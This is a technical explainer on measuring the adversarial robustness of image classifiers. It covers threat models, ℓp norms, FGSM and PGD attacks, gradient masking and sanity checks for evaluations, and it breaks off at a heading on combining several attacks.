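# Robust accuracy: measuring adversarial robustness by the worst case over several attacks

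## What robust accuracy measures and what must be fixed first

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly when an adversary may alter each input within stated limits. Most work on it concerns image classifiers, and researchers usually estimate it by attacking the model and counting the inputs it still labels correctly. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls it "adversarial accuracy", and *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) calls it both "post-adversarial accuracy" and "post-attack accuracy".

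A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes one score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier returns the label with the largest number. CIFAR-10, the running example below, is a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three brightness values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, so the network receives a list of 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The test set holds 10,000 images.

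Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is large when the network puts its confidence in the wrong label. The gradient shows how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. An attacker can leave the weights alone and take the gradient with respect to the 3,072 input values instead, which shows whether brightening or darkening each value pushes the network towards a mistake. Thousands of tiny changes, each in the harmful direction, can add up to a different label on a picture that looks the same to a person. Such an input is called an adversarial example. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces early instances of such attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004, and dates the gradient method for neural networks to 2013, when two groups found it independently. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the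 Robustness of Neural Networks*, fooled a large image classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest change an image file can record.

### The threat model

No classifier can withstand an adversary who can change the input without limit, for example by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a ship. A robustness figure therefore needs a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues describe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, the claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivial to refute.

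An attacker may aim for a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted one). In malware detection, the only mistake that matters may be classifying a malicious program as benign. Robust accuracy normally assumes an untargeted attack, so any wrong label counts. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give three competing definitions of an adversarial example in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. Under the first, the model gives the altered input a different label from the one it gave the original. Under the second, the model's label for the altered input is wrong for that input, and under the third, it is wrong for the original. The three definitions nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the changes are small, but they differ on inputs the model originally got wrong. If an alteration happens to correct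 the mistake, the altered input is an adversarial example under the first definition but not under the third, which is the one robust accuracy uses.

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, which obtain the model's confidence in each label, and decision-based ones, which obtain only the final label. Attacks that rely on anything between full knowledge and none are gray-box. Robust accuracy is measured against white-box attacks by default. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

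The last thing to fix is which changes are permitted. For images, researchers usually cap the size of the change in some norm. A norm is a rule for combining the changes to all the pixel values, 3,072 of them in a CIFAR-10 image, into one size. The table applies four norms to two very different alterations of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Norm | What it measures | Every value moves by 8/255 | One value moves from 0 to 1 |
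|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values change | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance: the root of the sum of squares | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |

The faint change across the whole picture is 96 times as large as the single bright dot under ℓ1, but only 1/32 as large under ℓ∞. For ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead of colour values, so a pixel counts once however many of its three colours change. Their figure for the middle column would be 1,024. None of the four accurately measures what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

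The cap is written ε. The most common setting on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, which means the adversary may change every colour value at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps on its scale, or about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses this setting and also ε = 0.5 in ℓ2. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so a score under one norm can't replace a score under the other. For example, the ℓ2 limit allows a single colour value to change by half its range, which is far more than 8/255. The ℓ∞ limit allows the uniform change in the table, whose ℓ2 size is more than three times 0.5.

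The perturbation limit ε has to be small enough that an image's correct label stays correct. Carlini and colleagues point out that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and that at 0.5 an adversary can turn any image into solid grey, so no classifier could beat guessing.

Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a norm bound, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited. They defend it on the grounds that a model that fails against small ℓp changes (the family that includes the norms in the table) will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. Robustness to small ℓp changes does not imply robustness to anything more realistic, so on this view a low score is more informative than a high one.

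### The definition, and why attacks give an upper bound

Take n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, and a classifier f. Write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then

RA(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every permitted δ ]

where "permitted" means, in the running case, that no entry of δ exceeds 8/255 in size and that xᵢ + δ is still a valid image. Making no change at all is always permitted, so an input that the model gets wrong unaltered counts as a failure. It follows that robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly.

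The formula contains no attacker. It asks whether a harmful δ exists, whoever might find it and by whatever means. Knowledge and access enter only when someone tries to estimate the quantity by running an attack a, which takes each input xᵢ and returns an altered version a(xᵢ) inside the permitted region:

RAₐ(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ]

If the model is right under every permitted change to an input, it is right under the particular change that the attack produced, so every input that scores 1 in the first sum also scores 1 in the second. Hence RA ≤ RAₐ for any attack. An input may survive the attack and still have an adversarial example elsewhere in the permitted region, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust on that input. A successful attack does prove that the model fails on it, since anyone can check the altered image.

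This sets robust accuracy apart from ordinary test accuracy, which can come out too high or too low depending on the sample. The error from a weak attack always makes the model look more robust than it is. Uesato and colleagues show how large this error can be. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a defence called PixelDefend scored 75% under its original style of evaluation and less than 10% under a stronger attack. A denoising defence for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, went from 75% to 0%. Neither model had changed between the two measurements. For adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, the bound stayed at about 47% under the same test. A reader could not have known from the original scores alone that the lowest was the one to believe.

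Stronger attacks tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy, as does running several attacks and counting an input as robust only if all of them fail. Methods that prove that an input has no adversarial examples give a lower bound, called certified accuracy.

Computing robust accuracy exactly is generally impractical because the permitted region around an image contains far too many candidates to try, and no known shortcut works in general. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. A problem is NP-hard if an algorithm that always solved it in time growing only polynomially with the problem's size would prove P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

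Most of these networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is just a linear function, and finding its worst point in a box is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The difficulty is that m ReLUs can have up to 2ᵐ patterns of on and off. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, use this structure to repair gaps in an earlier, widely cited proof, and show that one hidden layer and a single output are enough for NP-hardness. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that the hardness does not depend on awkwardly shaped input regions. They prove that checking that such a network has no bad input is coNP-hard, which is equally intractable,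 over any region with volume, including those set by ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. These results concern the hardest networks of a given size, and exact methods do settle some small ones, but Croce and colleagues report that such methods do not scale to the models that people want to compare.

### An average of worst cases

Robust accuracy averages over inputs and takes the worst case over perturbations. Both halves matter for reading a score.

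The familiar alternative averages over both the images and the changes made to them. Croce and colleagues keep separate leaderboards for common corruptions, which are unintended damage to images. These leaderboards score models by their accuracy averaged over the types and severities of corruption, without searching for the most harmful change. This average is easy to estimate because a few hundred or a few thousand random samples give a good answer.

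Random sampling is nearly useless for measuring the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. After a million random trials, the chance of having seen even one failure is just under 0.1%, so random testing will hardly ever distinguish this system from one that never fails. Suppose that, for some CIFAR-10 image, one in a billion of the perturbations within 8/255 changes the predicted label. Robust accuracy counts that image as a failure even though random noise would almost never expose it, and an attack that follows the gradient may well find the bad perturbation in a hundred steps. Robust accuracy is also useful when no attacker is expected, because if a powerful adversary tries to make the system fail and cannot, that is strong evidence that unforeseen noise will not make it fail either.

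Robust accuracy takes the worst case over attacks on each input, but then averages over inputs, which is less strict. A robust accuracy of 60% on CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test set, doesn't show whether the vulnerable 40% are spread evenly across classes or consist of, say, every cat, dog, bird and deer. The average also covers only a fixed set of test images. Uesato and colleagues distinguish robust accuracy from worst-case risk, the greatest loss on any input that could occur, for which the neighbourhoods of some test points are only a proxy. Where one catastrophic error is unacceptable, even a very high robust accuracy doesn't establish that none will occur.

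### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Papers on attacks tend to report the attack success rate instead, and converting between the two goes wrong easily because authors divide by different things. Suppose a model labels 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly (clean accuracy 90%) and still has 4,500 right after the attack (robust accuracy 45%, as far as this attack can tell). The attack has broken 4,500 of the 9,000 images that were there to be broken, a success rate of 50%. In general,

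attack success rate = 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

when the count covers correctly classified inputs only. An author who divides the same 4,500 by all 10,000 images gets 45%, and one who counts every wrong answer after the attack, old errors included, gets 55%.

The first convention is common. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine sound, video and text, uses it so that the model's ordinary mistakes do not inflate the attack's success rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar images, uses the same formula but calls the result the "fooling rate", and gives "error rate" as an older name. Under this convention, the success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only when clean accuracy is 100%, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) reports a success rate of 11.0% against an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, and equates this with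 an accuracy of 87.58% under attack. Dividing 87.58% by 0.89, the share of attacks that failed, gives an implied clean accuracy of 98.4%. A reader who has only the success rate cannot calculate robust accuracy.

*RobustBlack* prefers the attack success rate because robust accuracy doesn't separate the damage done by attacks from the errors a model makes without them. But the success rate can also mislead. If a classifier answers "ship" to every image, no perturbation can change its answer, so the attack success rate is 0%, which suggests a perfect defence. Its clean accuracy and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both 10%, so either measure should be reported with clean accuracy to show how good the classifier was before the attack.

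Clean accuracy also matters because defences tend to lower it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists at ε = 8/255. On average they have 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, which by the formula above is a success rate of just under 20%. The best undefended model in the comparison has 99.5% clean accuracy, 5.9 points more than the most robust model. Part of a gap like that comes from differences in architecture, so Bunzel also compares each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a closely related design. In that comparison, the defended models' clean accuracy is 7.59 points lower on average, whereas it is 12.01 points lower when they are all compared with the best undefended model.

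Whether a defense is worth the clean accuracy it loses depends on how often attacks happen. If the undefended model gets nothing right under attack, the defended model with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy makes fewer errors overall only when adversaries tamper with more than about 7% of the inputs. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. Carlini and colleagues observe that they often are not, since an error that an adversary has chosen may do far more damage than a random one. They also say that where attacks are rare and such errors do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much.

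### Minimum distance as the alternative

One can also measure how far the adversary has to move each input before the model mislabels it, and report the mean or median distance instead of counting failures at a fixed ε. Carlini and Wagner measure attacks this way. An input the model already mislabels has distance 0.

An input counts towards robust accuracy at ε exactly when its minimum distance is greater than ε, so the full list of distances gives robust accuracy at every ε. Plotting these values gives the robustness–perturbation curve. A single summary number, such as the mean distance, loses much of this information. Suppose one model has a minimum distance of 0.03 on every image, and another has 0 on half the images and 0.06 on the rest. Both average 0.03, but at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) the first has a robust accuracy of 0% and the second 50%.

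Distance is most useful when there is no limit on the size of the adversary's perturbation, because a competent attack then succeeds every time and the success rate no longer distinguishes models. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers and succeeded on nearly 100% of inputs, so it ranked the models by the distortion the attacks had needed.

Attacks also give only an upper bound when the measure is the minimum distance to an adversarial example. An attack that finds one at distance 0.05 shows that the minimum is at most 0.05, but a better attack may find a closer one. Computing the true minimum is also no easier than computing true robust accuracy. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, for the ℓ1 norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of roughly ln n of the true minimum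 in a network of n neurons, unless P = NP.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) argues that the distance to the nearest adversarial example conveys little about how common such examples are. The same is true of robust accuracy, which scores an image zero whether only one permitted perturbation causes a misclassification or half of them do.

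## Running a single attack, and how its score goes wrong

A model has one true robust accuracy at a given ε, but the measured figure depends heavily on the attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network and attacked it at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 86.0% on adversarial examples made for an ordinary network of the same design, 56.1% against a one-step attack using its own gradients, and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. All three figures are upper bounds on the network's true robust accuracy, but the first is almost useless because it is barely below the clean accuracy of 87.3%.

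### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker runs the image x through the network and computes the loss J for the correct label y. One backward pass through the network then gives the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every colour value by the full ε in that direction:

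x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attacker adds 8/255 to each value with a positive gradient and subtracts 8/255 from each value with a negative gradient, regardless of the gradient's size. The attacker then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

Using only the signs of the gradients is the best choice if the loss is linear near the image. A change δ would then raise the loss by Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for the i-th value. The ℓ∞ limit caps each δᵢ separately, so the sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The loss then rises by ε Σ |gᵢ|. If the gradients have average size m, the rise at ε = 8/255 is about 96m. Random noise of the same size barely raises the loss, because the increases and decreases from individual values mostly cancel.

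FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression, which passes a linear score through a fixed increasing function. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25, and no other attack within that limit could have raised it further.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, and training can make the linear approximation worse where FGSM relies on it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples and cut its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way at larger ε, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness against a many-step attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was meant to demonstrate how linearly networks behave, not to test robustness,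 and they advise against using it as the only attack.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because this is the same as descending the negative loss. For an ℓ∞ limit, the projection clips each value separately. Suppose one colour value is 120 on the 0 to 255 scale. With ε = 8, it can range from 112 to 128. If the attack starts it at 125 with a step size of 2 and the gradient is positive twice, the value goes to 127 and then to 129, which the projection clips to 128. The other 3,071 values change at the same time, which may make this value's gradient negative,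 and the next step would then lower it to 126.

The attack usually starts at a random point in the permitted region, because the gradient at the original image can differ from the gradients nearby. A careful evaluator repeats the attack from several random points (restarts) and counts the image as robust only if every run fails. At ε = 0.3, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier was 93.2% after 40 steps from one starting point and 91.8% after 100 steps. With 20 starting points, it fell to 90.4% and 89.3%, respectively.

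Mądry and colleagues argued that further searching of this kind would gain little. They ran PGD on a handful of images, from 100,000 random starting points for each, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher losses than PGD. Later attacks have lowered the score by only a few points for adversarially trained networks like theirs, but PGD has overstated the robustness of many other networks by tens of points.

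### Step size, iterations and loss

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured how much an attack's settings affect robust accuracy. They attacked 43 published models under ℓ∞ limits with 100 iterations and five restarts, varying the step size and the loss. The losses were cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, which is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one and is positive exactly when the network errs. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for six of their CIFAR-10 models, each named after the researchers who published it. The limit is 8/255, except for the Atzmon model, where it is 0.031.

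| Model | Clean | Cross-entropy, step ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | Margin loss, step ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | Four attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry 2018 | 87.14 | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 45.98 | 45.82 | 47.47 | 44.04 |
| Zhang and Wang 2019 | 89.98 | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 | 55.98 | 55.30 | 48.59 | 36.64 |
| Mustafa 2019 | 89.16 | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 | 18.27 | 14.75 | 4.42 | 0.28 |
| Chan 2020 | 93.79 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 9.67 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 5.51 | 0.26 |
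| Atzmon 2019 | 81.30 | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.94 | 40.37 | 40.28 | 42.30 | 40.22 |
| Pang 2020 | 93.52 | 85.72 | 85.73 | 85.67 | 1.88 | 0.54 | 1.42 | 0.00 |

A step of 2ε spans the whole permitted range, so it moves a value to one edge wherever it started. PGD then jumps between corners of the permitted box and never tries points inside it. This weakens the attack by about a point and a half on the Mądry model, and by nearly eight points on the Chan model under cross-entropy. On the Zhang and Wang and Mustafa models, however, the 2ε step is by far the most effective of the three. Croce and Hein think it likely that such defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient locally doesn't help, and that the large step works better because it amounts to an informed random search. Any step size fixed in advance will make some models look more robust than they are.

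The number of iterations matters most when it is small. A value that starts at one edge of its range has to travel 2ε to reach the other, so the step size times the number of iterations should be at least 2ε. Mądry and colleagues' seven-step attack on CIFAR-10 moved each value by 2/255 per step, or 14/255 in total, which is less than the full range of 16/255. It left 50.0% accuracy, while 20 steps of the same size left 45.8%. Far beyond that point, extra iterations may achieve nothing, so a 1,000-step attack isn't necessarily strong. In Croce and Hein's runs of 1,000 iterations, PGD with a fixed step size tended to level off early. Their variant Auto-PGD, which shrinks its steps when progress stalls, reached a higher loss.

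Changing the loss can have the largest effect. On the Pang model, PGD with a step of ε/4 leaves 85.73% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0.54% with the margin loss, using the same network, ε, number of iterations and number of restarts. Neither loss is always better, since cross-entropy is about a point stronger on the Mądry model. Averaged over all 43 models, the best of the fixed-step versions of PGD leaves 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. A reader couldn't tell from this four-point difference in the averages that the results differ by 85 points on one model.

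### Why cross-entropy fails on a confident network

The failure on the Atzmon model comes from the formula for the gradient. Write z_i for the logit of label i and p_i for the probability that softmax gives it. Then

∇ₓ(−log p_y) = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

Every term has a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident. When p_y is close to 1, p_y − 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes, even if a small change to the image would change the logits a lot.

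PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so their size doesn't matter unless they are rounded to zero. Computers usually store these numbers in a format whose smallest positive value is around 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything much smaller becomes exactly zero. Zero has no sign, so the attack leaves the corresponding input value unchanged.

One line of code that multiplies a network's logits by a large constant can cause this without making the network any more robust. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct label a logit of 4 and every other label 0. Softmax turns these into a probability of 86% for the correct label and about 1.6% for each of the others, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which label has the largest logit on any image, altered or not, so the network's predictions, clean accuracy and robust accuracy all stay the same. But each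 wrong label now has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which the computer stores as zero, so the cross-entropy gradient is zero too.

Croce and Hein ran this experiment in reverse on the CIFAR-10 network of Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images and recorded the fraction of gradient entries that were exactly zero. With the original logits, almost every entry was zero and the attack barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant greatly lowered the measured accuracy, although it changed none of the network's decisions.

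On the full test set, cross-entropy PGD reduced this model's accuracy from 81.30% on clean images to 78.94%. The margin loss, whose gradient contains no probabilities, reduced it to about 40%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they evidently hadn't relied on cross-entropy PGD. But PGD is the most common attack and cross-entropy is its usual loss, so anyone who ran only the usual test on this model would get nearly twice the correct figure. The size of the margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so a sufficiently extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. Croce and Hein therefore propose the difference of logits ratio loss, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled.

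### Gradient masking and obscurity

A model masks its gradients when they are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. This can be accidental or deliberate. The gradients may be too small, as in the Atzmon model, or a step such as rounding may leave the model without any. The gradients may also be noisy because the model uses randomness, or point in an unhelpful direction near the original image, as can happen after training on one-step attacks.

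Masking is a property of the model, whereas a badly chosen step size is a fault of the attack, but the two have the same effect on the score. Uesato and colleagues define a quantity that covers both. The true adversarial risk L is the average over test inputs of the greatest loss that any permitted change can cause. Since nobody can compute L for a large network, evaluators choose an attack a and report a surrogate L̂(a), the average loss on the inputs that this attack produces. The difference is the model's obscurity to the attack:

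obscurity(a) = L − L̂(a)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, L is one minus the true robust accuracy and L̂(a) is one minus the measured one. Obscurity is then the number of points by which the attack overstates robust accuracy. Obscurity can't be computed either, because it depends on L, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. For example, PixelDefend's measured robust accuracy dropped from 75% to under 10% under a stronger attack, so its obscurity to the first attack was more than 65 points.

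Uesato and colleagues argue that it is easier to predict obscurity (whether the chosen attack would miss a new defence's adversarial examples if they existed) than robustness (whether the defence has none). An attack that needs gradients, for example, would clearly miss them on a model that rounds its inputs. The researchers attacked several defences that they expected to fail on these grounds, and one that they did not.

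Some of the tests required an attack that needs no gradients. They used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a method from the 1990s for optimising functions that one can evaluate but not differentiate. At each step, SPSA draws a random list v with one entry, +1 or −1, for every input value. It evaluates the attacker's loss J at two points on either side of the current image, a small distance h away along v, and computes

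ĝ = v · [J(x + hv) − J(x − hv)] / 2h

If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the fraction is close to Σ gⱼvⱼ. Multiplying by vᵢ turns the i-th term into gᵢ, because vᵢ² = 1, and every other term into gⱼvᵢvⱼ, which is equally likely to be positive or negative and averages to zero over many draws. The average is therefore close to gᵢ, the i-th component of the gradient. SPSA uses this average to take a step, then projects back into the permitted region, as PGD does. Because h is finite rather than infinitesimal, the estimate remains useful where the exact gradient is zero, missing or wildly variable.

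This attack takes far more computation than PGD. At every step, Uesato and colleagues averaged estimates from 8,192 random directions, each of which takes two runs of the model, while a PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass.

| Defence | Data and ε | Original attack | Accuracy | Stronger attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM on the undefended network | 75% | SPSA | under 10% |
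| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | Examples made for the undefended network | 75% | PGD on denoiser and classifier together | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | Examples made for 21 fixed versions of the model | 36% | Gradient steps that sample the random choices | about 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | PGD on the undefended network | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
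| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to "purify" each input before classification. The purification is a long optimisation, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through it. Because of this, the original evaluators used adversarial examples made for the undefended network. Uesato and colleagues instead used SPSA to attack the whole pipeline, but this took so much computation that they could test only 100 images, so their figure is rough. The guided denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network placed in front of the classifier, so PGD could attack the two together without any special method. The original attack had targeted the classifier without the denoiser.

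Adversarial training was the defence they expected to hold up. SPSA did worse against it than PGD and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images, so adding SPSA barely lowered the bound. They call this far from conclusive, but it is what one would expect if PGD had already found adversarial examples for nearly all the images that have them.

### Checks that expose a failed attack

Carlini and colleagues collected sanity checks for deciding whether to believe an attack's result. Most rely on simple logical relations between attacks, so a violation shows that an attack has missed adversarial examples, but not why.

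An iterative attack such as PGD should do better than a one-step attack such as FGSM, because it can move just as far and also adjust its direction at each step. If FGSM finds more adversarial examples, PGD probably has a bug or a bad step size, or the gradients stop being useful a short distance from the image. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each iteration to check that it moves fairly steadily in the attacker's favour. Such a plot can reveal a broken attack, but it is a poor guide to how robust the model is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD runs on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and found similar loss curves for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy.

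White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, since an attacker who knows the whole model can always ignore that knowledge and run the black-box attack. If the black-box attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading the white-box attack. Croce and Hein compared a cross-entropy gradient attack with Square Attack, a black-box attack based on random search, on the same models. As expected, the Mądry model had lower accuracy under the gradient attack (44.75%) than under Square Attack (53.10%). But the Atzmon model had 79.67% accuracy under the gradient attack and 47.99% under Square Attack, and the Pang model had 89.48% and 35.82%. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, because a gradient attack that lowers accuracy more on average may still miss adversarial examples that a black-box attack finds. They also recommend trying a few hundred thousand random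 perturbations on about a hundred images. If any succeed where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs improvement.

Increasing the perturbation limit ε should never raise accuracy. Every change allowed under a smaller limit is also allowed under a larger one, so adversarial examples found at the smaller limit still work at the larger one. If the robustness–perturbation curve rises anywhere, the attack at the larger ε has missed examples that were already found at a smaller ε.

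At a large enough ε, accuracy has to fall to chance or below. On CIFAR-10, it can be at most 10% once ε reaches 0.5, because the adversary can then turn every image grey. Mądry and colleagues use this argument against an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. At ε = 1, the adversary can replace any image with any other, so accuracy should be zero for any classifier that doesn't give every image the same label.

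Recent work still runs into this problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for paper ballots, tested a small network called ResNet-20 with PGD and several related attacks, all using cross-entropy. At ε = 255/255, where accuracy should have been 0%, one iterative attack left it at 16%. Only the one-step FGSM reached 0% on any version of the network at that limit, which is a second warning sign. The study concluded that the network was masking its gradients under cross-entropy, and then changed the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Every model except one, called Hyperprior, failed against 400 steps of PGD with a high ε, and the paper also attributes that exception to gradient masking.

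Doubling the number of iterations should leave the score unchanged. If accuracy drops, the attack had not converged, and the new score may also be too high. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks at 8/255 with a step size of 1/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but that some evaluations have needed a million. They add that few realistic adversaries could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, so stopping early is hard to justify as part of the threat model.

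A flat score in this last check shows only that the attack has stopped making progress. An attack with no gradient to follow stops immediately, so its score is flat too. The Atzmon model, for example, stayed at 78.94% under all three step sizes. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, reports that more PGD steps and more restarts reduced its CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only slightly, and takes this as a sign that the model is free of gradient obfuscation, another name for masking. *MemLoss* also evaluated its models with AutoAttack, a standard suite of several attacks, which is much better evidence.

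### Models that mask their gradients and still pass

Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and that completely ineffective defences probably exist that satisfy all of it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found one that satisfies a closely related list. Athalye and colleagues had published five signs of masking in 2018:

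- one-step attacks beat iterative ones
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones
- unbounded attacks fail to reach 100% success
- random sampling finds adversarial examples
- a larger limit does not increase the attack's success

They had warned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound.

The counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values each time the network runs, and learns during training how much to add. Its inventors had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked them at ε = 4/255 with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. The network without noise scored 50.94% and the one with noise in its weights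 scored 60.60%, an apparent gain of almost ten points.

That attack computed each gradient from a single random draw of the noise, but the network used a different draw the next time it classified the image. Popovic and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 25 draws before every step, a technique called expectation over transformation. The noisy network's score fell to 44.50%, more than six points below that of the network with only adversarial training. They tried 16 combinations of noise type, ε and architecture, including a transformer on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. All 16 looked more robust than their plain counterparts under ordinary PGD but were less robust when the attack used averaged gradients.

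The signs of masking were probably missing because the noise had only partly spoiled the gradients. Before averaging, the noisy network scored 71.24% under FGSM and 60.60% under PGD. Both scores were too high, but both attacks still worked to some extent, and the iterative attack, PGD, still beat the one-step attack, FGSM, as it should. Comparing attacks reveals masking that weakens one much more than another, but it can miss masking that weakens them all.

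Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the list of tests, but say that even this may not cover every kind of masking. For example, averaging would not fix gradients that the evaluator's own software computes incorrectly. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes this problem in defences that purify images with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many steps. The evaluation code returned incorrect gradients through those steps, and later researchers had to correct it. The review also reports that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can appear more robust than it is because some of its training settings cause masking.

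## Combining several attacks into one score

Running several attacks on one model gives several accuracy figures, each an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. Researchers who want a single number can average the figures, take the lowest, or count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it. Applied to the same attack runs, these methods can give results that differ by tens of percentage points and can rank two models in opposite orders.

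### The three scores and their order

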